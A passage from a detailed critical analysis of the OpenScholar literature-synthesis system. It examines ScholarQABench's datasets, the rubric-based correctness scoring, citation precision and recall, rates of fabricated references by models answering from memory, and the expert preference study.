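Training also helped the small model handle more passages. Every model received ten passages per question for the scores above, but Asai and colleagues also varied the number from 5 to 25. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B's correctness peaked at ten passages, and it did even worse on citations, with citation F1 falling as low as 10. The trained 8B model kept up its performance with as many as 20 passages. Its citation F1 declined somewhat but stayed around 40, similar to that of Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times its size.

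The ordinary model had room for all the passages but made poor use of them. Meta built Llama 3.1 to accept up to 128,000 tokens, and 25 passages of 250 words come to only about 6,000 words, well under a tenth of that limit. OpenScholar-8B may have used the passages better because its training examples could be up to 10,000 tokens long, which is enough for roughly 20 passages with a question and an answer.

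Each new search in the loop adds passages to the ones the model already has. An untrained 8B model does best with ten passages, so if it starts with ten, even a search that finds useful papers could make its answer worse. The trained model can handle more passages, but perhaps not as many as the loop could add. If it started with ten and three searches each added ten more, it would have 40 by the last revision, well beyond the range the team tested. That might partly explain why OpenScholar-8B's citations were slightly better without self-feedback.

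## How correctness was measured

OpenScholar led GPT-4o by 6.1 points and PaperQA2 by 5.5 in correctness on ScholarQABench, the OpenScholar team's own benchmark. The *Nature* abstract, which Price reprints, describes the benchmark as 2,967 questions written by experts in four disciplines, but it reports the two leads for "a challenging multi-paper synthesis task". That task has only 100 questions, all in computer science. Nature Asia's press release gives the leads without mentioning the task, so readers could easily assume that they cover all four disciplines.

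### The seven datasets

ScholarQABench consists of seven datasets. Asai and colleagues adapted SciFact, PubMedQA and QASA from earlier research, and a single paper is enough to answer each question in these three. Experts wrote the questions in the other four, and answering those generally takes several papers.

| Dataset | Field | Questions | Reference for scoring correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
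| SciFact | Biomedicine | 208 | True or false |
| PubMedQA | Biomedicine | 843 | Yes or no |
| QASA | Computer science | 1,375 | Written answer |
| ScholarQA-CS | Computer science | 100 | Rubric |
| ScholarQA-Bio | Biomedicine | 1,451 | None |
| ScholarQA-Neuro | Neuroscience | 1,308 | None |
| ScholarQA-Multi | Computer science, physics, biomedicine | 108 | Written answer, but no correctness score |

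The last four rows add up to the 2,967 questions reported in the abstract. Of these, 2,759 (93%) are in ScholarQA-Bio and ScholarQA-Neuro and have no reference answers. Six experts wrote them by picking papers in their own fields and thinking of literature questions the papers' authors might have had, with at most ten per paper. Their instructions allowed for some questions turning out to have no answer.

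The team left out reference answers for the biomedicine and neuroscience datasets because of the cost. Experts took 56 minutes on average to write each answer for ScholarQA-Multi. Without references, the team can score only the citations in the biomedicine and neuroscience answers, and the copy of the benchmark's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *ScholarQABench* (2024) lists no other measure for these two datasets. Their 2,759 answers therefore don't affect a system's correctness score, even if all of them are wrong.

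The abstract also mentions 208 long-form answers by experts. ScholarQA-Multi has 108 of them, so the other 100 are presumably the computer science rubrics, which are lists of points rather than answers.

For ScholarQA-Multi, the team used Prometheus, a language model made for grading text, to compare each system's answers with the experts'. It graded organisation, relevance and coverage from 1 to 5. Scientists also judged answers to these questions, and the 51% and 70% preference figures come from their judgements.

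### Writing the rubrics

Computer scientists with PhDs wrote the 100 questions in ScholarQA-CS, on topics such as networks, algorithms and human-computer interaction. Two other annotators then wrote the rubrics. For each question, an annotator searched the literature for about 40 minutes, without help from language models, and listed the points a good answer should contain. They marked each point as a "must-have" or a "nice-to-have" and added supporting quotes. The average rubric has 4.4 points.

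After that, the annotators spent 20 to 50 minutes reading answers from four AI systems and could revise their lists. The team later tested two of these systems, GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro (a commercial AI search service), against OpenScholar. If an annotator added a good point from GPT-4o's answer, GPT-4o would probably score well on that point. This gave GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro an advantage over OpenScholar.

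To test how much the rubrics depend on who writes them, both annotators wrote rubrics for the same ten questions. The team scored the four systems' answers with each annotator's rubrics and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. It averaged 79.3, where 100 is a perfect correlation. But the scores included general qualities such as length, which are the same whichever rubric the judge uses, and this raises the correlation. Without those qualities, it was 59.5. The lower figure better measures whether two experts want the same content, although ten questions with four answers each are too few for a precise estimate.

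Later work at Ai2 criticized the rubrics. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) warns that systems could "game" lists that reflect two people's preferences. It keeps the 100 questions for developing a successor benchmark but replaces the rubrics. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked three kinds of rubric for 25 of the questions. The original, human-written rubrics won 28% of their pairings. Rubrics that a language model wrote from memory won 40%, and rubrics that combined points from several AI systems' reports won 70%. The combined rubrics were Ai2's new method, and the experts ranked partly by comprehensiveness, which favours a combined list over one person's. Still, the human-written rubrics also did worse than those written from memory.

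### From a rubric to a score

An OpenAI model acts as the judge. (The preprint calls it "GPT4o-turbo", which isn't the name of any OpenAI release, so it is probably GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo.) It gives the answer a score from 0 to 1 for each point in the rubric, depending on how fully the answer covers it. These scores make up 60% of the total. The other 40% is for general qualities: length, expertise, citations and excerpts, meaning quoted text from the sources. As a formula:

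correctness = 60 × (Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ) + 40 × g

Here sᵢ is the score for point i, and wᵢ is its weight, which is 2 for a must-have and 1 for a nice-to-have. The score for the general qualities is g, also from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, someone asks how to detect faulty sensors in a large network. The rubric has three must-haves: comparing a sensor with its neighbours, using models trained on past readings, and the difficulty of telling a fault from a real event. It also has one nice-to-have, a short explanation of what sensor networks are.

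Answers A and B have the same content. Both fully cover the two methods and half cover the difficulty, but neither explains sensor networks. Each gets a weighted sum of 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5 out of 7, which gives 42.9 of the 60 points. A comes from a model working from memory and has no sources, while B has citations and excerpts. Asai and colleagues don't say how they divide the other 40 points among the four general qualities, so ten for each is an assumption.

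| Part of the score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric points (out of 60) | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Length (out of 10) | 8 | 8 |
| Expertise (out of 10) | 8 | 8 |
| Citations (out of 10) | 0 | 9 |
| Excerpts (out of 10) | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 58.9 | 76.9 |

B is no more correct than A, but it scores 18 points higher for "correctness". That gap is three times OpenScholar-8B's lead over GPT-4o. It is reasonable for a benchmark to reward sources, because researchers need them, but the team also reports a separate citation score, so citations count towards both correctness and citation scores.

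The rubric also doesn't penalize errors. If B included a false claim about a third method, it would keep all its rubric points, and its score would drop only if the judge marked it down for expertise. The score measures coverage and presentation more than correctness in the everyday sense.

A could gain 8.6 points by adding a few sentences on what sensor networks are, even though the person who asked almost certainly knows. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that annotators often wanted background, elaboration or challenges that the question didn't strictly require, and that language models are good at producing background. This weakness in the benchmark puts systems that answer the question directly at a disadvantage.

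Another Ai2 team found the same problem when building a newer system. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 30% of the rubrics require background information. The team made the first section of every report an introduction or background, then tested the system on the benchmark. Many users may like an introduction, but any system can now gain points by adding one, without finding better papers.

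It is also uncertain how well a language model can stand in for an expert judge. On the successor benchmark, Hwang and colleagues compared a model's scores with experts' choices between pairs of reports. With ties as a third possible outcome, the model agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with each other (55.0%).

### The results

The table gives the preprint's scores for every system on the 100 computer science questions, and Prometheus's average grades on ScholarQA-Multi. "Plain retrieval" again means a single answer written from the top passages.

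| System | Correctness (out of 100) | Prometheus's grade (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 4.51 |
| OpenScholar-70B | 52.5 | 4.03 |
| GPT-4o with plain retrieval | 52.4 | 4.03 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 4.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with plain retrieval | 48.5 | 4.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with plain retrieval | 46.7 | 4.22 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 3.82 |
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 4.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 44.9 | 3.82 |
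| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 41.9 | 3.79 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | 4.15 |

No answer is simply right or wrong, so OpenScholar-8B's 6.1-point lead over GPT-4o does not mean that it got 6.1% more questions right.

GPT-4o with plain retrieval scores 1.3 points higher than OpenScholar-8B. The headline result therefore shows that a small model with a good search system can beat a much larger model that answers without retrieval, but not that the small model writes better answers from the same kind of material.

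A fairer test of OpenScholar's own process compares it with plain retrieval by the same model. The process accounts for 5.3 of the 12.7 points that GPT-4o gains and 4.0 of the 7.6 points that Llama 3.1 70B gains.

OpenScholar's process raises GPT-4o's grade from Prometheus considerably, but OpenScholar-8B and OpenScholar-70B both get lower grades than the ordinary Llama models with plain retrieval. These results are weak evidence because Prometheus's grades agree poorly with those of human experts. Asai and colleagues found correlations of at most 0.34 for organisation and 0.15 for coverage, and slightly negative correlations for relevance.

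### Questions about a single paper

The three older datasets have simpler scores. For SciFact and PubMedQA, correctness is the percentage of right answers. The team removed questions whose answer was "maybe" or "not enough information" and withheld the abstracts that came with the questions, so each system had to find the evidence itself or rely on memory. QASA uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much of an answer's wording appears in the same order in a reference answer.

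| System | SciFact | PubMedQA | QASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 77.8 | 65.8 | 21.2 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 76.0 | 76.4 | 23.0 |
| OpenScholar-70B | 82.1 | 79.6 | 23.4 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 81.3 | 74.8 | 18.7 |

OpenScholar-8B is well ahead of GPT-4o on PubMedQA but slightly behind on SciFact. On QASA, GPT-4o does worse with OpenScholar's process than without it. That result may be weak evidence about quality, because ROUGE-L gives a low score to a good answer that is worded differently from the reference answer. Asai and colleagues note that such measures correlate poorly with human judgement, which was one of their reasons for developing rubrics.

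### Scores without the general qualities

The preprint gives only total scores for the 100 computer science questions. Singh and colleagues later reran the evaluation and also reported scores for the rubric points alone. The last column below is not in their paper, but follows from the other two columns if the rubric points count for 60% of the total and the general qualities for 40%.

| System | Rubric points alone | Total | General qualities (calculated) |
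|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 59.7 | 47.5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 52.4 | 48.6 | 43 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 49.3 | 53.5 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 48.8 | 47.3 | 45 |
| PaperQA2 | 38.7 | 51.4 | 70 |

GPT-4o did better on the points that the annotators wanted to see when it answered from memory than when it used OpenScholar's search and revision process. In this rerun, OpenScholar-GPT-4o's total score was still 6.0 points higher than that of GPT-4o alone, because it lost 6.2 points on the rubric but gained 12.2 on the general qualities. That gain very likely came from citations and excerpts, because Asai and colleagues say that systems lacking either one tend to do badly even when the rest of the answer scores well.

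Singh and colleagues mark GPT-4o's scores as inflated because the annotators had seen answers from four AI systems while working on the rubrics. That could explain part of GPT-4o's score of 59.7, but not the results of the two Llama models, which were not among those four systems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with no access to papers, covered about as many of the annotators' points as OpenScholar-GPT-4o did.

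This is the most serious problem for the claim about correctness, because it suggests that OpenScholar's advantage on this benchmark comes mainly from giving sources rather than from covering more of what an expert would expect. The rerun did not include OpenScholar-8B, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of that model's 6.1-point lead. But OpenScholar-8B's total in the preprint was lower than OpenScholar-GPT-4o's, and it would be surprising if its lead came mostly from the rubric.

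The rerun also indicates how unstable the scores are. OpenScholar-GPT-4o scored 57.7 in the preprint and 53.5 in the rerun, which Singh and colleagues attribute to variation between runs of the judge. Its lead over GPT-4o alone shrank from 12.7 points to 6.0. When they switched to a newer version of GPT-4o as the judge, OpenScholar-GPT-4o rose to 59.9 and GPT-4o alone to 54.1, although the order of the systems stayed roughly the same. Scores from different evaluations are therefore comparable only if they use the same judge, and even then a gap of a few points may not mean much.

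### How fair the comparisons were

GPT-4o had no search in the headline comparison, but the team also published GPT-4o's result with plain retrieval, so readers can make a stricter comparison. Some of the bias favoured GPT-4o, because the annotators had read its answers and the judge came from the same company. Asai and colleagues avoided reference answers written by language models partly because such answers can favour models from the same family, and a judge might do the same.

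PaperQA2 is a closer rival, because it also searches papers and uses GPT-4o to rank, summarise and write. Its developers had released the code but not their collection of papers, so Asai and colleagues ran the code on PDFs of papers that OpenScholar's own search and Semantic Scholar had suggested. They had no access to paywalled papers, which they acknowledge may have made their version less effective than the original. But using similar papers for both systems makes it easier to compare how they write answers.

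The type of question probably mattered as well. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PaperQA2, tested it on 248 multiple-choice questions, which require a system to find one fact and choose the right option. On the ScholarQA-Multi questions, PaperQA2's answers averaged 167 words, compared with 579 for OpenScholar-8B and 716 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o. Short answers have little room for background, so PaperQA2 was likely to lose points on the rubrics regardless of which papers it had.

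In the rerun, Singh and colleagues gave PaperQA2 passages from their own newer search system, and it scored 51.4, up from 45.6 in the preprint. That is slightly above OpenScholar-8B's 51.1, although the two scores come from different runs. OpenScholar-8B's 5.5-point lead over PaperQA2's preprint score could easily be due to the papers PaperQA2 received or to variation in the judge.

The comparison with Perplexity Pro is the weakest. The service offered no way for programs to send it questions, so the team automated a web browser and saved the text of each answer, but couldn't recover the details of its citations. Missing citations and excerpts reduce the general part of the score, so Perplexity Pro's score of 40.0, the lowest of any system, probably reflects how the team collected the answers more than their content. Prometheus, which did not grade citations, gave Perplexity Pro 4.15 and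 OpenScholar-8B 4.12 on ScholarQA-Multi.

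## Whether the citations are real and support the text

An AI-written answer can cite a paper that doesn't exist (a fabricated citation) or one that doesn't support the claim it's cited for (an unsupported citation). It can also leave out a citation for a claim that needs one.

OpenScholar's design almost rules out fabricated citations. The model cites by writing a number, which the software links to a retrieved passage from a real paper. The model doesn't have to produce an author, title or journal, so it has little opportunity to invent one, although it can still write out a reference from its training data. It also decides which sentences need a citation and which passage to cite for each, and it can get both wrong.

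An answer in Asai and colleagues' appendix contains likely examples of both errors. The question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer includes the uncited claim that capsules 100 to 200 micrometres wide "can effectively bypass" the barrier. It also claims that the capsules' strength helps them survive the crossing, and cites a paper on making small capsules to deliver gene products to the brains of rodents. Capsules 100 to 200 micrometres wide are thicker than a typical human hair and can't pass from the blood into the brain, so the researchers probably implanted them, in which case the paper doesn't support the claim.

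### Fabricated references

To count fabricated references, the team had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer questions from memory and list the titles of the papers they cited. The team then checked whether papers with those titles exist. The preprint gives these averages per answer:

| Model | Computer science: references | Invented | Biomedicine: references | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 9.65 | 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
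| GPT-4o alone | 5.74 | 4.52 (78.7%) | 5.24 | 4.97 (94.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 6.14 | 4.78 (78.1%) | 6.98 | 6.74 (96.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 5.20 | 4.79 (92.1%) | 5.58 | 5.46 (97.6%) |

GPT-4o gave a little over one real reference per answer in computer science and about one for every four answers in biomedicine. The preprint doesn't report how many answers the team checked, or how closely a reference's title had to match a real paper's to count.

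The published range for GPT-4o, 78–90%, does not match this table, which gives 79% and 95%. The range appears in the abstracts of both the preprint and the *Nature* article, and in press releases from Nature Asia and the University of Washington. Elsewhere, the preprint says that models without retrieval invented 78–98% of their references, which fits the table if the Llama models are included. The 90 may be a slip for 98. The published range understates the problem, since the correct figures for GPT-4o are higher.

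Nature Asia wrote that GPT-4o hallucinated citations "around 78–90% of the time", which is also easy to misread. The figure is the percentage of GPT-4o's references that were hallucinated, not the percentage of its answers that contained hallucinated references.

The more important qualification is that GPT-4o had no access to papers. The table doesn't include GPT-4o with retrieval, but OpenScholar-GPT-4o cites passages in the same way as OpenScholar-8B, so it would probably have invented almost no references either. The difference between 95% and zero comes from looking papers up, and other systems that do this also invent few references. *ScholarEval* (2025), for example, found a rate of at least 1% for OpenAI's Deep Research.

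### Citation recall, precision and F1

Checking whether a real paper supports a statement takes more work. Asai and colleagues do this with two scores defined in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023).

Citation recall is the share of sentences that have proper support:

recall = supported sentences / all sentences

A sentence counts as supported if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, taken together, back everything in it.

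Citation precision is the share of citations that are apt:

precision = apt citations / all citations

A citation is apt if its sentence is supported and the citation isn't superfluous. A citation is superfluous if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations are enough to support it.

Citation F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

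F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall. A system with a precision of 90 and a recall of 10 gets an F1 of 18, while an ordinary average would be 50. This stops a system from getting a high score by citing one thing correctly and leaving everything else without a source.

The invented bird example can show how this works. Suppose an answer has five sentences and cites six passages, A to F.

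| Sentence | Citations | Supported? | Apt citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit buildings attract birds that migrate at night. | A | Yes | A |
| Birds often circle above bright lights instead of flying on. | B, C | Yes, by B alone | B |
| Caged birds kept their direction under green light but lost it under red. | D, E | Yes: D covers green and E covers red | D, E |
| Light disorients young birds more than adults. | F | No | None |
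| The effect is strongest on cloudy nights. | None | No | None |

Three of the five sentences are supported, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations are apt, so precision is 67%. F1 is 2 × 67 × 60 / (67 + 60), or about 63.

The fourth sentence has a citation that doesn't support it, and the fifth has no citation. Both sentences count as zero for recall, so readers can't tell from a low recall which problem is more common. Only the first problem lowers precision. If the model added another irrelevant citation to the fifth sentence, recall would stay at 60%, but precision would fall to 57%.

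None of these scores measures whether a statement is true. If a paper is wrong and the answer repeats its error accurately, the citation gets full marks. Gao and colleagues also found that a system could get an almost perfect citation score by copying the top passage and citing it. They rely on separate scores for fluency and correctness to catch this. On ScholarQABench's biomedicine and neuroscience questions, which have only a citation score, a system that copied passages would score very well.

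### The scores

The table gives the preprint's citation F1 scores, out of 100, for the four sets of questions that need several papers to answer. Perplexity Pro has no citation scores.

| System | Computer science | Mixed fields (ScholarQA-Multi) | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 47.9 | 42.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenScholar-70B | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
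| PaperQA2 | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with plain retrieval | 26.1 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with plain retrieval | 24.5 | 41.4 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o with plain retrieval | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B or 70B alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

OpenScholar's process improves citations. Each of the three versions scores 2 to 22 points higher than the corresponding model with plain retrieval on all four sets, though part of the 8B version's gain comes from its further training. The citation scores are better evidence for the process than the correctness scores, because the gains are mostly larger and appear in several fields.

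PaperQA2 scores higher for citations than OpenScholar-8B on three of the four sets, although the difference in computer science is only 0.1. OpenScholar-70B beats PaperQA2 on two sets and loses on the other two, and OpenScholar-GPT-4o loses on all four. The University of Washington's statement that OpenScholar "outperformed all the systems it was tested against" is therefore wrong for citations. PaperQA2's answers are much shorter, which Asai and colleagues say limits their coverage, but these results give no reason to prefer OpenScholar-8B if a reader mainly wants accurate citations.

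OpenScholar-GPT-4o has the highest correctness score of the three versions but the lowest citation F1 on every set except biomedicine.

When GPT-4o cited papers from memory, its scores were close to zero, even in computer science, where about a fifth of its references were real. Asai and colleagues found that most of the real papers didn't support the statements they were cited for. But the researchers compared each statement only with the paper's abstract, while OpenScholar's citations could come from the full text, so some of GPT-4o's real references may have supported a detail that the abstract leaves out. With so few real references, this can't have changed the overall result much.

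### What a score near 50 means

OpenScholar-8B's score of 42.8 on the mixed set combines a precision of 42.5 and a recall of 43.2. Its answers there have 21.6 citations on average, so about nine passed the test and twelve failed. (The model starts with ten passages, so the 21.6 probably includes repeated citations of the same passage.) This doesn't mean twelve citations per answer are wrong, because the test is strict in some ways and the model that applies it makes mistakes.

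Citation recall is strict partly because it seems to require a citation for every sentence of at least 50 characters. The team left out shorter sentences, which are often headings, but the preprint's appendix describes no other filter. Uncited introductions, transitions and summaries of earlier points therefore seem to lower recall.

Asai and colleagues say that their scores "might be overly strict" because they ignore citations in neighbouring sentences. Many people use one citation for two or three sentences about the same study. *DeepScholar-Bench* allows for this by also counting a sentence as supported if the sources cited just before or after it back everything it claims. The OpenScholar team doesn't report scores under such a rule, so the preprint doesn't show how much higher they would be.

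This defence works better for recall than for precision. A more generous rule would help sentences that have no citation of their own, but it would help much less when a cited passage doesn't support the sentence it's attached to. More than half of OpenScholar-8B's citations failed the precision test.

Precision can also be too strict in other ways. If a sentence makes two claims and the cited passage supports only one, both the sentence and the citation fail. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a case in which one passage supports a whole sentence and a second passage supports half of it. The second citation counts as superfluous, even though a reader might find it useful. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) warns that this definition of precision may penalise answers with many citations too heavily. That could affect OpenScholar-8B more than the other systems.

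Ai2's researchers later relaxed some of these rules. In the successor benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined, a citation that partially supports a claim counts towards precision, and recall is calculated per claim instead of per sentence.

### How reliable the automatic scorer is

To check whether a passage supports a sentence, the team used a language model with 3 billion parameters, a version of AttrScore from *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It classifies the passage as fully supporting the sentence, contradicting it, or not containing enough information to tell.

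Yue and colleagues tested this version on 242 hand-checked statements from Microsoft's New Bing search engine. It chose the right category 75% of the time, but only 56% of the time on a larger set of artificial examples. It did worst on contradictions, which the models in the study most often mistook for support. Citation F1 depends only on whether the source supports the statement, so confusing the other two categories doesn't affect the score. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) tested AttrScore on this simpler choice, using answers to questions about scientific papers, and it agreed with human judgements 76% of the time.

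An error rate of about one in four has a large effect on these scores. If the scorer marked only three in four properly supported sentences as supported, even an answer with perfect citations would have a recall of about 75. But the scorer also accepts some unsupported sentences, so the true figure could be higher or lower than reported.

Yue and colleagues list a disregard for numerical values among the main causes of scoring errors. In the preprint, one of OpenScholar-8B's answers, about models for searching text, gives the error of a "bi-directional encoder-based method" on the same dataset as 0.0167, 0.0131 and 0.0156 in three sentences, only the last of which cites a paper. The figures can't all be right if they describe the same model. A scorer that gives little weight to numbers could accept a citation for any of them, as long as the cited passage was about the same subject.

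The scorer may also have trouble with sentences that have several citations. To calculate recall, it must process all the cited passages at once. Yue and colleagues trained it on inputs of at most 512 tokens, and two of OpenScholar's 250-word passages together exceed that limit.

Still, this method allows scores well above 50. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), from a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and partner universities, used the same benchmark and definitions. GLM-5, a model with about 700 billion parameters, scored 67.0 in biomedicine and 68.5 in neuroscience with keyword search over OpenScholar's own datastore, and 73.8 and 79.4 with the team's new search system. Many of OpenScholar-8B's failures are therefore probably real shortcomings, not just results of a strict test.

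A linked citation in OpenScholar leads to a real paper, probably on the right subject, but the paper may not support the exact statement. The true share of unsupported citations is unknown, because Asai and colleagues left a detailed human check of citation accuracy to future work. Anyone who plans to rely on a statement needs to open the cited paper.

Other AI systems have this problem too. Yue and colleagues (2023) cite a human evaluation by Liu and colleagues (2023), which found that references fully supported only 52% of the statements from AI search engines.

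### "On par with human experts"

The preprint's appendix gives the basis for the claim that OpenScholar cites as accurately as experts. The team ran the experts' 108 answers from ScholarQA-Multi through the same automatic scorer as the systems' answers. The experts had to copy the paragraph that supported each citation, or its core sentences if it was very long, so the scorer had a passage to compare with each statement.

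The preprint gives precision and recall for the experts but not F1, which the table calculates from the two.

| Answers written by | Words | Citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 42.8 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 37.5 |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 42.2 | 47.2 |
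| GPT-4o alone | 281 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

OpenScholar-8B and the experts have almost the same score, about 43 out of 100. The claim accurately describes these scores, but neither press release gives them or mentions that they come from an automatic scorer.

The experts' score is surprisingly low, given that they have several years of research experience and chose each passage to support their answer. One printed expert answer helps explain why. It addresses how to stop lipid nanoparticles, tiny fat-based capsules for delivering drugs, from collecting only in the liver. The answer has 11 sentences, all longer than 50 characters, and four of them have a citation, so its recall can't exceed 36% even if every citation is perfect. The other seven sentences mostly introduce a topic or make a general point, and few readers would object to them. If a citation in the sentence before or after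 also counted, seven of the 11 would have one.

The expert also got one citation wrong. The fourth citation follows the claim that particles made of both lipids and polymers could reduce accumulation in the liver, but the copied passage is about treating an eye cancer and doesn't mention the liver. The other three passages support their sentences fairly well. Counting those three as supported gives a recall of 27%, a precision of 75% and an F1 of 40, close to the experts' average. This is only one answer, but it suggests that much of the experts' low score comes from their writing style, which the test penalises.

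If so, equal scores don't necessarily mean equally reliable citations. An expert may lose points for leaving general statements uncited, while OpenScholar-8B, which cites far more often, may lose them for citing passages that don't fit. Precision is a more direct comparison, and those scores are also close, at 44.4 and 42.5. But the scorer may favour the systems on precision, because a model that writes from a passage tends to keep close to its wording, which makes the support easy to recognise, while an expert is more likely to combine a source with background knowledge.

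Matching the experts on this test is also less impressive than it sounds. On the same 108 questions, Llama 3.1 70B with plain retrieval came within 2 points of the experts without any of OpenScholar's extra steps, and PaperQA2 beat them by 4 points. OpenScholar-70B beat them by 12, but few people would conclude from this that it cites much more accurately than a scientist does.

OpenScholar-8B is also the only version that matched the experts on citations. OpenScholar-GPT-4o, which did best in the scientists' comparisons, scored about 5 points below the experts. Asai and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that it does "slightly worse", but in the abstract they claim parity for OpenScholar in general.

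## How experts compared its answers with human ones

The figures of 51% and 70% come from a study in which researchers chose between two answers to the same question, one by a machine and one by another researcher. This study is the main evidence that OpenScholar matches experts in overall quality. The claim that it matches them in citation accuracy is based on an automatic scorer. The figures below come from the preprint unless another source is named.

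### The writers and the judges

The study used the 108 questions in ScholarQA-Multi. Twelve doctoral students and postdocs at American research institutions wrote both the questions and the human answers. All had at least three years of research experience and several publications. Asai and colleagues asked them for questions they really wanted answered, rather than ones they could already answer. The writers could search with Google, Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar, but couldn't use language models. Each answer took 56 minutes on average.

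The team ran the same questions through OpenScholar-8B, OpenScholar-GPT-4o and GPT-4o alone. Sixteen researchers judged the results. Twelve of them had also written answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. Judges saw each question with one machine answer and one human answer, unlabelled and in random order. They scored both answers from 1 to 5 for organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, then picked the better one or declared a tie, and could explain their choice. Each comparison took five minutes on average.

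One to three people judged each pair of answers, depending on who was available. Their agreement was 0.68, which Hwang and colleagues list as 68%. In Hwang and colleagues' own study of AI-written reports, experts agreed only 55% of the time, but agreement rose to 73% when the study included only two systems of clearly different quality. OpenScholar's long answers and the experts' short ones were probably easy to tell apart too, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that OpenScholar's judges were more careful.

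The experts saw GPT-4o's answers only with the whole OpenScholar process or with no papers at all. A useful third comparison would have been plain retrieval, where GPT-4o is simply given the top passages. In the automatic tests, this alone brought more than half of GPT-4o's gain in correctness, but the experts' judgements can't show whether it would also explain more than half of their preference.

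### Wins, ties and losses

The table shows how often the judges preferred each system's answer to the human one. The lead is the share of wins minus the share of losses, in percentage points.

| System | Win | Tie | Loss | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | +46.8 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | +13.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | −22.3 |

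With so few questions, chance could easily shift these figures. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of wins and n is the number of judgements. For OpenScholar-8B, with p = 0.508 and n = 108, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the true share could be between 41% and 60%.

This calculation assumes that the 108 results are independent, but they aren't entirely. The same 12 people wrote all the human answers, and a judge who preferred long answers would have affected many results. The real margin of error is probably wider.

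The number of judgements is also unclear, because no whole number out of 108 gives 50.8%. The three percentages for OpenScholar-8B would fit 33 wins, 8 ties and 24 losses out of 65 judgements, or twice those numbers out of 130. The percentages could also be averages over several judges per question. If there were only 65 judgements, the margin of error would be 12 points.

OpenScholar-8B, the fully open version, won 51% of its comparisons with the experts' answers, lost 37% and tied the rest. Its lead of 13.9 points has a margin of error of about 17 points, under the same assumptions and with n = 108. It may have been somewhat better than the experts, about as good or slightly worse, so "matched" is a fair description. The other two results are clearer. Chance is very unlikely to explain OpenScholar-GPT-4o's lead of 46.8 points, and GPT-4o alone did worse than the experts by more than the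 margin of error.

### Scores for each quality

The next table gives the average scores out of 5 and the share of answers that the judges rated useful. The figures in brackets show how far each system was above or below the human answers in the same comparison.

| System | Coverage | Relevance | Organisation | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 4.38 (+0.9) | 4.30 (0.0) | 4.47 (+0.8) | 80.0% (+22.5) |
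| OpenScholar-8B | 4.30 (+0.7) | 4.00 (−0.4) | 3.82 (−0.3) | 72.1% (+8.7) |
| GPT-4o alone | 4.06 (−0.2) | 4.50 (−0.1) | 4.63 (+0.4) | 69.7% (−13.9) |

OpenScholar-8B's answers covered more than the experts' but were less organised and less relevant. GPT-4o on its own wrote the best-organised answers of the three systems but covered less than OpenScholar-8B, and the judges preferred the experts' answers to its own. Coverage seems to have mattered most to the judges, since it was the only one of these three qualities on which OpenScholar-8B beat the experts.

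An answer counted as "useful" if it scored 4 or 5 for usefulness. According to the judges' instructions, a 4 is for a great summary in which they might check minor details in one or two papers. A 5 is for an answer they "can fully trust", with no need to check details or search for more papers. It is surprising that 80% of OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers met one of these demanding descriptions, given that most of its citations failed the automatic test.

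### Why the human answers' scores changed

Subtracting the figures in brackets gives the scores of the human answers, and these vary a lot with the machine answer beside them.

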